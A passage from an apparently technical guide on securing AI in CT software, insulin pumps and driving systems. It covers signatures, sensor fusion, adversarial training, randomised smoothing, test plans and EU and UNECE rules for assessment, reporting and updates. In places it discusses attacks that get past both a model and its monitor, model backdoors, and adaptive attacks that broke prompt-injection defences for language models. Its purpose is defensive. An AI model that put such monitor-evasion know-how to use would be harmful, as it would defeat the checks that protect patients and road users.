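The maker of the CT software has already chosen to have scans signed at the scanner. The radiologist's viewer should check the signature too, because a forged scan could otherwise deceive the radiologist, who is supposed to catch the software's errors. An insulin pump can authenticate readings from its glucose sensor in a similar way.

A valid signature does not prove that the data are current. An attacker could record a genuine morning reading of 12 and resend it in the afternoon. Each message therefore needs a timestamp or sequence number inside the signed part, and the pump has to reject old messages.

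Authentication does not detect manipulation that happens before signing. A camera would correctly sign its image of an altered road sign, and a clinic that signs scans on arrival would also sign one that a patient brought on a tampered disc. Clusmann and colleagues list such outside images among the possible routes of attack. If a scan lacks a signature from the original scanner, the software can show the same warning as for other unsigned scans.

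Pulse fingerprinting is a weak form of authentication for light. Manufacturers introduced it to stop lidars from interfering with each other. More complex patterns would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or leave less power for measuring distance. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication also requires a known group of trusted senders, but a car on a public road must also obey a stranger who holds up a warning sign after an accident.

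### Comparing sensors

An attacker who can deceive one sensor may not be able to deceive three. UN R155 suggests comparing data from different sources, but the designer has to decide what the car should do when the sources disagree. Suppose the camera, radar and lidar each miss a real obstacle in 2 per cent of situations and report one that isn't there in 0.1 per cent, and that their errors are independent.

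| | Brake if any sensor reports an obstacle | Brake if at least two agree |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacle missed, no attack | 0.0008% | 0.12% |
| Real obstacle missed, lidar blinded | 0.04% | 4% |
| Needless braking, no attack | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| Needless braking, false obstacle in lidar | 100% | 0.2% |

The first rule protects against hidden obstacles but lets anyone with a suitable laser stop the car. The second prevents that, but if the lidar is blinded, both remaining sensors have to detect an obstacle before the car brakes. A better design would treat a blinded lidar as absent instead of taking its lack of detections as evidence that the road is clear. The car could then brake when either of the other two sensors reports an obstacle, and slow down because it has lost a sensor.

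The real figures would be worse, because fog affects both cameras and lidar and an attacker can choose a foggy day. Sato and colleagues think sensor fusion helps but is far from a sufficient defence, because driverless cars rely heavily on lidar and researchers have also found weaknesses in cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Having several lidars on one car adds less protection than one might expect, because usually only one of them covers each area.

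### Consistency over time

Real objects move in predictable ways. An approaching lorry, for example, is 20 metres ahead a moment before it is 10 metres ahead. A system that requires an obstacle to appear in several successive frames will therefore filter out many brief false signals.

At 20 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of frames would raise 720 false alarms an hour. Requiring three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm would reduce this to about one every 14 hours if errors were independent, but successive frames look alike, so the improvement would be smaller. The three frames take 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 5 metres.

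This defence fails against an attack that is consistent. Sato and colleagues were able to hide a person from a stationary lidar for more than 100 seconds. A glucose monitor can reject a reading that jumps faster than the body allows, but not readings that slowly drift away from the true value. The pump therefore also needs a limit on the total insulin it may give over several hours, and should prompt the patient to do a finger-prick test before exceeding that limit.

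### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on deliberately altered inputs. For each example, a program first looks for the most harmful change within the limit ε, and the training then adjusts the weights to give the correct answer anyway:

min<sub>θ</sub> (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> + δ), y<sub>i</sub>)

If the search for each change takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as long. The maker of the CT software decided against this method because the model would miss more bleeds on ordinary scans.

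Adversarial training protects only against the kind of change used in training. A traffic-sign model trained against faint noise over the whole image may still misread a sign with a sticker. Even within the limit set for changes in training, the search for harmful changes may have missed a worse one that a better attack would find. An attack success rate of 30 per cent after adversarial training therefore applies only to the attack tested, and the rate has to be measured again with attacks designed for the retrained model.

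### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever method the attacker uses. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how much an attacker can change the input without changing the answer.

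Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the model gives the most common answer, A, on a noisy copy, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability that it gives the second most common answer, B. The attacker moves the input by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse.

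1. Moving the input shifts the noisy copies by r in one direction. In the worst case, the model answers A on exactly those copies that the shift makes rarer, which are the ones whose noise in that direction is below σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>). After the shift, the probability of A is Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − r/σ).
2. In the worst case for B, the model answers B on the copies at the opposite end, which the shift makes more common. The probability of B rises to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>) + r/σ).
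3. Φ always increases, so A remains ahead as long as Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − r/σ > Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>) + r/σ.

Solving for r gives r < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>))

With σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), R = 0.25 × (1.2816 + 1.2816), or about 0.64.

A distance of 0.64 is very small for an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes all of them equally, the guarantee covers a change of 0.64/√150,528 = 0.00165 per value, or 0.42 of 255 grey levels. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values from 0 to 1, a distance of √3 = 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. The guarantee therefore provides almost no assurance against a sticker. The answer may still be correct beyond R, but there is no proof that it is.

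The noise is also much stronger than the changes it protects against. A standard deviation of 0.5 corresponds to about 127 grey levels, enough to hide a small bleed. Less noise would preserve more detail but shrink R in proportion if the probabilities stayed the same. The maker can only estimate p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> by running the model on many noisy copies of each image, and should use cautious limits for both. At 1,000 copies per image, a camera recording 20 images a second would need 20,000 model runs a second. Smoothing could be worth testing for the CT software, which has more time, but signing the scans protects against much larger changes.

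### Anomaly detection and false alarms

A monitor can look for signs of manipulation without knowing the correct answer. Sato and colleagues expect their attacks to be easy to recognise because the attacks leave an unusual random pattern in the lidar data. A monitor for medical images could search for text where a scan should have none, although many genuine images contain a patient's name or a mark for the left side. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally warned of inconsistent watermarks in the video. An attacker who knows what a monitor looks for can try to avoid detection.

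Attacks are so rare that even a good monitor will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 patients a year and one of the scans has been altered. A monitor that detects 90 per cent of altered scans but also flags 1 per cent of normal ones will raise about 100 false alarms a year and probably one genuine one. A radiologist who has dismissed 60 warnings without finding anything wrong may pay little attention to the next. If the warnings went to a technician instead, the technician could compare each flagged scan with the scanner's original and get a definite answer in a few minutes.

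In a car, a false alarm can cause an accident. The fleet in the earlier risk analysis drives 40 million motorway hours a year. If a monitor made each car brake hard for no reason once every 10,000 hours, the fleet would have 4,000 such events a year, some with a lorry close behind. The monitor might prevent far fewer attacks than that. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) lists rear-end collisions among the consequences of a false obstacle, so an overcautious monitor could cause the same kind of accident as the attack it is meant to stop.

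The response should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a false alarm would do. If the camera and map disagree about the speed limit, the motorway system can keep the lower limit. If the lidar data look random for half a second, the system can increase the distance to the car in front. It should brake hard only when it has good evidence of an obstacle, whether or not it suspects an attack.

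### Falling back to a safe state or a person

When a monitor raises an alarm, the product needs a fallback that is safer than continuing to operate normally. This is simple for the CT software, because the radiologist can read the scan without it. The insulin pump should return to a preset dose and alert the patient. Stopping altogether would be safe only briefly, since a patient without insulin can become seriously ill within hours.

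When the motorway system issues a takeover request, UN Regulation No. 157 normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in that time, and the lidar attack began 110 metres away. The system must therefore be able to drive safely for those 10 seconds without relying on the lidar, which is possible only if the designers have kept enough independent information from the cameras and radar. Sato and colleagues say that how best to recover is an open problem and depends on the situation, but they expect slowing down would often help.

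If the driver does not respond, stopping on the hard shoulder is much safer than stopping in the lane. But an attacker may want cars to stop, and one who can trigger this fallback from the roadside could halt one car after another at the same place. After several unexplained alarms at one location, the carmaker could switch the motorway system off on that stretch and ask drivers to take over well before they reach it.

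## Testing the defences and presenting the evidence

A manufacturer that has added signatures, monitors and fallbacks must still show that they withstand deliberate attack. UN R155 requires carmakers to test their security measures before approval. From August 2028, a notified body can ask the manufacturer of the CT software for similar proof under the AI Act.

### The test plan

A test plan states what the maker claims and which result would refute the claim. The figures in these two examples are illustrative.

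| Entry | CT software | Motorway driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A scan altered on the hospital network gets no score, and the radiologist sees a warning | An altered speed-limit sign never makes the car speed up by more than 20 km/h |
| Attacker's access | Can read and change network traffic and knows the design, but has no signing key | Has bought the car and copied its model, but can alter only the signs |
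| Attack types | Changed pixels or patient data, old scans sent again, removed signatures | Stickers, printed signs, projected signs |
| Conditions | Every supported scanner, day and night shifts | Daylight, darkness and rain, up to 130 km/h, including places where the map is out of date |
| Pass mark | No altered scan scored in 300 attempts; at most 2% of genuine scans rejected | No excessive speed increase in 300 attempts; at most one false alarm in 1,000 hours |
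| Testers | Outside firm | Separate team, plus an outside laboratory |

The maker should sign and date the pass marks and test conditions before the first test. Otherwise, if 4 of 300 attacks succeed, the maker could decide afterwards that those four were unrealistic, or that 1.3 per cent is good enough. If the test conditions leave out places with outdated maps, a driving system could pass and still fail where an attacker would put stickers to mislead it.

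The independent testers need the design documents, the source code and the model's weights, and their fee should not depend on the result.

How long testers should keep trying is harder to settle. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* lists only one method for checking robustness to attacks, red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and it sets no minimum effort. The threat analysis is a sensible basis for setting one. If the carmaker based its rating on an expert attacker with a month to prepare, three days of testing by a generalist cannot support that rating.

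### Why the testers must know the defence

An adaptive attack is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats attempting such an attack as a necessary part of proposing any defence. If the developer changes the defence after the test, the testers have to design a new attack for the new version.

Published defences have a poor record under this kind of test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) defeated 13 defences recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported similar results for language models. They bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them in more than 90 per cent of attempts, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Many academic evaluations still use attacks that are not adapted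 to the defence, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tests protections for Google's Gemini model.

A defence can pass a weak test without making the product safer. Many attacks measure how the model's score changes when a pixel changes slightly, then move each pixel in the harmful direction. Suppose the CT software's maker rounds all brightness values to coarse steps before passing them to the model. A slight change now usually has no effect on the score, so the attack can't determine which way to move the pixels and fails. The harmful changes still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can search for them in another way. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls this gradient masking and warns that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how the testers applied them.

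Two simple checks can expose such errors. The first is to compare an adaptive attack with one that ignores the defence. The adaptive attack should nearly always do much better, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* treats similar results as a warning sign. The second is to remove the limit on how much the attack may change the input. Without that limit, an attacker can replace a scan with a picture of a healthy brain, so an attack that still fails is broken.

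Defences with a mathematical guarantee also need adaptive tests. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an attack that broke certified defences. The mathematics was sound, but the attack changed images by more than the guarantee covered, in ways that still looked natural. The system gave wrong answers and issued certificates for them.

A car or a hospital server stays in use for years, and anyone who buys one can try to copy the model. Some makers will object that a real attacker would not have their design documents or weights. They may be right that this is unlikely, and withholding the weights does make attacks harder. The maker can also report a result for an attacker without inside knowledge, provided it does not replace the result for an attacker who has it.

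### What to measure

The attack success rate depends on whether testers count attacks separately or together. Suppose the software finds the bleeds in 95 of 100 scans that contain one. Testers then try three attacks, which hide 10, 12 and 8 of those 95 bleeds, each on different scans. The best single attack has a success rate of 12/95, or 13 per cent, but an attacker who tries all three on every scan can hide 30 bleeds, or 32 per cent. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. The software's *accuracy under attack*, here the share of all bleeds it still finds, is then 65 per cent.

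If the product has a monitor, the key measure is how often the model errs and the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose the monitor flags 24 of the 30 successful attacks, leaving 6 of the 95 bleeds unnoticed, or 6 per cent. The testers then design a second attack to get past both the model and the monitor. It hides only 20 bleeds from the model, but the monitor flags just 2 of them, so 18 go unnoticed, or 19 per cent. Although the second attack fools the model less often, it is more dangerous to patients because three times as many bleeds go unnoticed.

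The manufacturer must measure detections and false alarms at the same setting, because almost any monitor can reach a detection rate of 99 per cent if it is also allowed to flag a third of the normal scans.

*Time to a safe state* runs from the first manipulated input until the product can no longer do harm because of it. Suppose a monitor in the motorway system needs half a second to recognise a lidar attack, the driver ignores the takeover request for 10 seconds, and the car then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. From 130 km/h, the car stops 19.5 seconds after the attack begins, having travelled about 540 metres. The testers should keep the attack going throughout and report the slowest run as well as the average. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* classes the handover to a person as a control, so an assessor could mark it as satisfied after seeing that the mechanism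 exists, although only a timed test can show whether it is fast enough.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

If an attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with 300 failures at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

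If 300 attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which matches the 3/n rule from the risk analysis. The limit would be 9.5 per cent after 30 failed attempts and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A single success among the 300 would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The limit applies only to the attack and conditions tested. However many times that attack fails, a better one could still succeed every time.

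Test attempts are often not independent, either. If the testers make 30 altered versions of each of 10 scans, the versions of one scan will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the testers have only 10 independent results, and the limit rises from 1 to 26 per cent. For road signs, 300 independent attempts require different signs, places and weather, which is slow and expensive. A carmaker might run thousands of attacks in simulation and repeat 60 on a test track. If all 60 fail, the limit for real signs is about 5 per cent.

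An attacker with a copy of the model could also test 1,000 sticker patterns at home and, if 1 per cent of them work, use only those 10 on the road. The test plan should therefore define one attempt as the attacker's whole effort against one scan or sign, including all the preparation that the assumed access allows.

Even a true error rate of 1 per cent can mean many misread signs across a fleet. If 20,000 cars using the motorway system pass an altered sign in one day, 200 of them would misread it at the 1 per cent limit. These errors would probably cluster at certain times of day, because all the cars run the same model. If the sign fools one car in low evening sun, it may fool most of the cars that pass in the same light.

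Suppose an intruder alters the scans of every patient with a bleed across a network of 100 hospitals for a month. If each hospital sees 500 such patients a year, that is about 4,200 people. If 1 per cent of the alterations worked, the software would miss 42 bleeds because of the attack, in addition to roughly 210 it would have missed anyway. Someone looking at the monthly totals might not suspect an intruder. The acceptable limit therefore has to be based on the number of people exposed, and 300 attempts may be far too few.

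### From a claim to the remaining doubt

An assurance argument connects a claim to the evidence for it and states what could still be wrong. The maker of the CT software might claim that a person who can change traffic on the hospital network, but has no signing key, cannot make the software pass a bleed as normal without the radiologist seeing a warning. That claim depends on five others:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
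|---|---|---|
| Any change to a scan breaks its signature | Established signature method; 300 different changes, all detected | Part of the file may lie outside the signature |
| An old scan cannot replace a new one | Signed timestamps; 50 resent scans, all rejected | Some scanners have wrong clocks |
| The software scores no scan without a valid signature | Code review and penetration test of the release version | A service setting may switch the check off |
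| The signing keys stay secret | Keys in protected hardware; audit of who has access | An insider at the signing device's maker |
| The radiologist sees the warning and reads the scan in time | Timings from five hospitals, including nights | Other hospitals, or a flood of unsigned scans |

The 1 per cent limit is of little use for the first row, because a signature check either has a flaw or it doesn't. A programming error in reading one file format, for example, could let every scan in that format through. Changing 300 different parts of the file gives much better evidence than changing 300 pixels.

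Some doubts are also more serious than others. A flood of unsigned scans would be obvious within hours, but a technician who switched off the signature check during a repair could leave a hospital unprotected for months without anyone noticing. The maker should remove the option to switch off the check from the release version before submitting the argument. It can accept the doubt about an insider at its supplier if it records who accepted it and what evidence would reopen the question.

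Attackers who control the scanner itself are outside this claim, and the maker's written justification already lists them as a remaining risk.

### What a notified body can demand

In an AI Act assessment, the notified body can do more than read the CT software's file. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the details of its powers:

- *Data:* where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data it needs, if appropriate by remote connection.
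- *Further tests:* it can require the maker to supply more evidence or carry out more tests.
- *Its own tests:* if the maker's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
- *The model:* it can get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

If the training data do not meet the requirements, the maker has to retrain the model before applying for a new assessment. A maker that discovers relabelled scans during the assessment therefore cannot continue just by adding a monitor.

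The restriction on the last power hampers security testing, because the most informative attacks use the model's weights. The notified body can largely avoid this problem by requiring the maker to commission an adaptive attack from an outside firm that has the weights. The notified body may also need scans the maker has never seen to run its own tests. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) asks for access to independent, well-documented datasets for this purpose.

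The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would have removed the provisions on data, tests and models that grant these powers, and added a mandatory audit of the quality system. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body, objected in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that in some sectors assessors could then have examined the organisation but not the AI system. They consider both examinations necessary. The European Parliament and Council kept the powers and added the audit. An audit of the quality system would reveal that nobody controls who changes labels, and a test of the model would reveal that it misses small bleeds, but neither would reliably reveal both problems.

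### Whether there are enough qualified assessors

At the end of 2025, there were 52 notified bodies for the MDR and 19 for the IVDR, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). Designation under the AI Act is separate and has been slow. Team-NB expected the procedures to begin in early 2027 if legislators acted quickly. The Commission has to keep a public list of the designated bodies (European Commission, *Article 35*), which a manufacturer should check before signing a contract.

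The number of assessors matters more than the number of bodies. In 2025 the member bodies' own assessment staff shrank by 8 per cent and their outside assessors by 21 per cent, which Team-NB describes as the first fall in employees in more than ten years. A new MDR certificate commonly takes 13 to 18 months. An 18-month assessment would have to start in February 2027 to finish by August 2028, and designation may only be starting around then. Team-NB had already warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could delay the AI Act, as Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. Its members have an interest in more time and simpler procedures, but the staff figures support the warning.

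Article 31(11) of the AI Act requires a notified body to have staff who know the relevant types of AI and the high-risk requirements, which include Article 15. The transitional rule allows MDR notified bodies to rely on a check that the designating authority made under device law. An authority that examined a notified body several years ago may never have asked whether anyone there could judge an adversarial test. Team-NB's survey gives the number of assessors but not how many have such skills. The maker of the CT software should ask early who will review its attack tests and whether that person has carried out such tests before.

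### What a type-approval authority checks

For vehicles, the authority or its technical service checks the carmaker's documents and then tests a vehicle, alone or with the carmaker, to verify that the documented measures are present. Verifying their presence does not establish that they work. For example, an engineer could confirm that the motorway system compares camera and map data without trying to defeat the comparison.

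Sampling can miss defects. If a carmaker has documented 60 measures, three are defective, and the authority picks 12 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three is about 50 per cent. Concentrating on high risks, as UN R155 requires, makes the authority more likely to find defects in the measures that matter most, provided the carmaker rated the risks honestly.

The burden of proving that the measures work falls on the carmaker. Under paragraph 5.1.3, the authority must refuse approval if the carmaker has not met the requirements for the vehicle type, and UNECE names four cases in particular:

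1. The carmaker did not carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, for example because it left out a threat listed in Annex 5.
2. It did not protect the vehicle against a risk it had identified, or its mitigations were not proportionate.
3. It did not adequately secure the parts of the vehicle's systems where owners can install additional software.
4. It did not test sufficiently, before approval, whether its security measures are effective.

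The fourth ground is the most useful for AI. Once a carmaker has listed altered road signs as a risk and named the map comparison as its protection, the authority can reject a test report that does not cover outdated maps.

That assumes someone at the authority notices the gap. UNECE requires the authority's staff to have cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment. It gives three vehicle standards as examples of what they should know, but none is specifically about attacks on machine learning.

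### Signs of weak evidence

An assessor with little time can learn a good deal from how the maker reports its tests.

| Sign | Why it matters | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Only digital attacks on a driving system | A change to an image file says little about a sticker seen from a moving car | Tests with real signs and sensors |
| No attack on the monitor | Attackers will try to get past the model and the monitor together | A joint attack, with the share of undetected errors |
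| Results from an earlier model version | Retraining or conversion can change how the model responds to an attack | Tests on the release file, with a matching hash |
| Adaptive attack no better than an ordinary one | The attack was probably badly designed | A second team, with the source code |
| "No successful attacks", without a number | Five failures are compatible with a success rate of 45% | The number of independent attempts |
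| Undated pass marks | The maker may have chosen them after seeing the results | The signed plan |
| A fix tested only against the attack that prompted it | The fix may stop that attack and no other | A new adaptive attack on the corrected version |

Outdated results are the easiest problem to miss, because the report may be otherwise excellent. Suppose the testers examined version 3.1 of the CT model in March, and the maker retrained it in May to recognise scans from a new type of scanner. The attack success rate in the report was then measured on a model that no hospital will use. Comparing the hash in the test report with the hash of the release file reveals the mismatch in a minute and requires no knowledge of AI.

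## Handling vulnerabilities, updates and incidents after release

A product that passed every test can have a known vulnerability within months, and its manufacturer often learns of it from someone outside the company. Two international standards, ISO/IEC 29147 on disclosing vulnerabilities and ISO/IEC 30111 on handling them, describe how any manufacturer should respond. IEC 81001-5-1 covers the same work for medical software.

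### From a stranger's email to a notice for hospitals

Suppose a researcher discovers that the CT software crashes when a scan file contains a false image size, and suspects that an attacker could use the crash to run code. The maker should publish a monitored security contact for such reports and promise not to sue people who report flaws in good faith. It should confirm receipt within a few days and agree with the researcher on a date, commonly 90 days away, before which neither side will publish details. This process is called coordinated disclosure. The NIS2 Directive requires each member state to name a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) that can mediate between researchers and manufacturers, which helps most when one flaw affects several manufacturers.

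An engineer then reproduces the crash on an isolated copy and works out which versions have the flaw. Most of the software industry rates a flaw's severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how easily someone could exploit the flaw and what that would do to data and systems. A device maker also has to assess the flaw in its safety risk analysis, because CVSS does not measure what happens to patients if the software crashes.

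Hospitals may need protection before the fix is ready. The maker could ask them to accept files only from their own scanners, or supply a small filter that rejects impossible image sizes. The fix may take one line of code, but the maker should also search the rest of the program for the same mistake, repeat the security tests and check that ordinary scans still get the same scores. It then signs the update and sends hospitals a notice stating which versions have the flaw, what to do and by when. The notice should leave out details that would help someone attack hospitals that have not yet updated.

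### Why a flaw in a model is harder to fix

A manufacturer can't remove a backdoor from an AI model by correcting a faulty line of code. It can filter out the known trigger, but the model may respond to others. Further training may also leave the backdoor in place, so the reliable remedy is to replace the model, which changes the whole product.

Suppose the old model missed 50 of 1,000 test bleeds and the new one also misses 50, but only 30 of the missed bleeds are the same. The detection rate is still 95 per cent, yet the software now misses 20 bleeds it used to find. The maker has to look at those 20 scans individually. If most came from one type of scanner, hospitals with that scanner would get a worse product, and the overall rate would not show it.

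After a report of a better adversarial attack, the manufacturer may add a safeguard around the model or narrow its intended use without correcting the model itself.

Public databases describe such flaws poorly. The most widely used, CVE, identifies a flaw by product and version number. That works for a software library, but developers copy, retrain and convert pre-trained models. Every altered file has a new hash, so a manufacturer that searches for the hash of a withdrawn model will not find a supplier's retrained copy.

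CVSS also underrates them. Suppose an attacker on the network can, with some difficulty, make the software pass a bleed as normal. Version 3.1 of CVSS treats this as a serious loss of integrity, with no loss of confidentiality or availability:

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22

The sum, rounded up, is 5.9 (medium). An easy remote attack that only copies images from the archive scores 7.5 (high). A hospital that patches in order of score would therefore fix the privacy flaw before the one that could endanger patients' lives. Version 4.0 of the scoring system lets users record a danger to safety, but the base score that databases usually show leaves it out.

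### Who must report what, and by when

Article 87 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the MDR, sets three time limits for reporting serious incidents, all counted from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. These limits are maximums, because the manufacturer must report as soon as it sees that a causal link with its device is reasonably possible.

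| Law | Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR | Device makers | Serious public health threat | 2 days |
| MDR | Device makers | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days |
| MDR | Device makers | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| MDR | Device makers | Field safety corrective action, such as a recall or urgent update | Before starting it, except in urgent cases |
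| AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk medical AI, from August 2028 | Breaches of fundamental-rights law only | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |
| UN R155 | Carmakers | Results of monitoring, including new attacks | At least once a year |
| NIS2 | Hospitals, device makers and carmakers, generally from medium size upwards | Significant incidents affecting their services | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report one month later |
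| COM(2025) 1023, not yet law | Device makers | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | 30 days |

The *MDR*'s reporting duty can apply before anyone is hurt. According to *Incident reports* by HALMED, Croatia's agency for medicines and medical devices, an incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to death or a serious deterioration in health. A backdoor that nobody has used could meet that definition. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the same time limits, but may send an incomplete report first.

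The *AI Act* adds little here for medical devices. Under an exception in Article 73, device makers have to report only infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the legislators left this exception in place. If an attack causes a missed bleed, the maker reports it under the MDR, but if a poisoned model detects bleeds less well in patients of one ethnic origin, the maker may also have to report discrimination under Article 73.

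The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify a device as high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, accordingly gives 2 August 2028 as the date from which reporting applies to products under Annex I. The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on the article and published a draft on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

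According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 89 of the MDR contains the same rule for devices. Overwriting a suspect model with a clean one may destroy the only evidence of what was wrong, so the maker should store the weights, training records and logs before anyone attempts a repair.

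Under *NIS2*, a hospital must send an early warning if ransomware shuts down its network, and a carmaker must do the same if an intruder stops its production. One event can trigger duties under two laws, for example when an attack on a device maker's cloud service also stops CT software from sorting scans. NIS2 is a directive, so national law sets the details.

UNECE requires carmakers to report more than once a year "if relevant", but does not define the phrase. A carmaker that learns in February of an attack on its motorway system should not wait for its December report. Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 also requires a carmaker to inform the authorities immediately if a vehicle presents a serious risk.

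The European Commission's proposal to reform the device laws, COM(2025) 1023, would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days and keep the two shorter limits. A new Article 87a would also require makers to use the Eudamed database to notify the CSIRTs and ENISA of any actively exploited vulnerability and any severe incident affecting a device's security. A maker that has already reported the event as a serious incident would not have to report it again, because the CSIRTs and ENISA would see the first report. Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026) points out that companies would have to sort events into clinical incidents, cyber incidents and events that are both.

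The proposed 30-day limit for reporting a flaw that attackers are already using is generous. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required the maker of a smart lock to send a first warning about such a flaw within 24 hours. There seems to be little reason for a CSIRT to learn of an exploited flaw in an insulin pump four weeks later than one in a lock. The proposed duty would also miss flaws that are not known to have been exploited, since "actively exploited" requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability.

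### When an update needs fresh approval

Under the MDR, what a maker must do before updating a device depends on the device's class and on the change. The maker of a class III device needs its notified body's approval before any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For most class IIb software, the maker must instead inform the notified body of planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. Under the MDR's transitional rules, where "significant change" has a narrower meaning, older devices can no longer rely on certificates issued under the previous directives if their design or purpose changes significantly. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group generally treats a changed algorithm as significant, but not a security update.

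The European Commission proposes a clearer system in which notified bodies would distinguish between changes that a manufacturer can make without notice, changes that require notice, and changes that require approval. The manufacturer and the notified body could also agree on a change control plan in advance.

The *AI Act* requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". According to the definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke, this is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A separate provision exempts changes determined in advance, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. The CT model's weights stay fixed between releases, so its maker cannot use that provision. However, retraining that was foreseen in the original assessment still does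 not require a new one, because it falls outside the definition of a substantial modification.

A manufacturer should therefore describe emergency retraining in its original technical documentation, including the permitted data sources, the tests and the minimum results. Otherwise, retraining to remove a backdoor could count as an unforeseen change that affects compliance with Article 15, even though the retraining improves compliance.

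*UN R156*, which governs vehicle software updates, entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) in the Official Journal of the European Union. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, EU law has required all new vehicle types to comply since 7 July 2024. Since 7 July 2026, the requirement has also covered all new complete vehicles whose makers change approved characteristics through updates after registration.

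The carmaker needs a software update management system, the counterpart of the CSMS. The update system's certificate is valid for at most three years, according to a presentation by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021). For every update, the carmaker must check whether the change affects an existing approval. An identifier called the RXSWIN, which represents all the software relevant to one approval, helps with this check. According to the software company itemis, the carmaker must be able to show at any time which versions an RXSWIN covers, and the rules apply to both workshop and wireless updates. A 2026 UN working paper, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises, interprets the newer version of the regulation as requiring an RXSWIN for every approval that an update assessment involves, unless the carmaker plans no updates for that system.

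| Update | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| CT software: corrected check of image size | No prior approval in most cases; the maker tests and documents it |
| CT software: yearly retraining within limits in the original file | Not a substantial modification under the AI Act |
| CT software: new model on a different pre-trained component | Notified body involved; possibly a substantial modification |
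| Car: corrected music app | No effect on the driving system's approval |
| Car: retrained camera model | Check against the approval under UN Regulation No. 157; an extension is likely |

Under UN R155, the carmaker must notify the approval authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance or the documents supporting its approval. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or require further tests.

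### Patching quickly and validating safely

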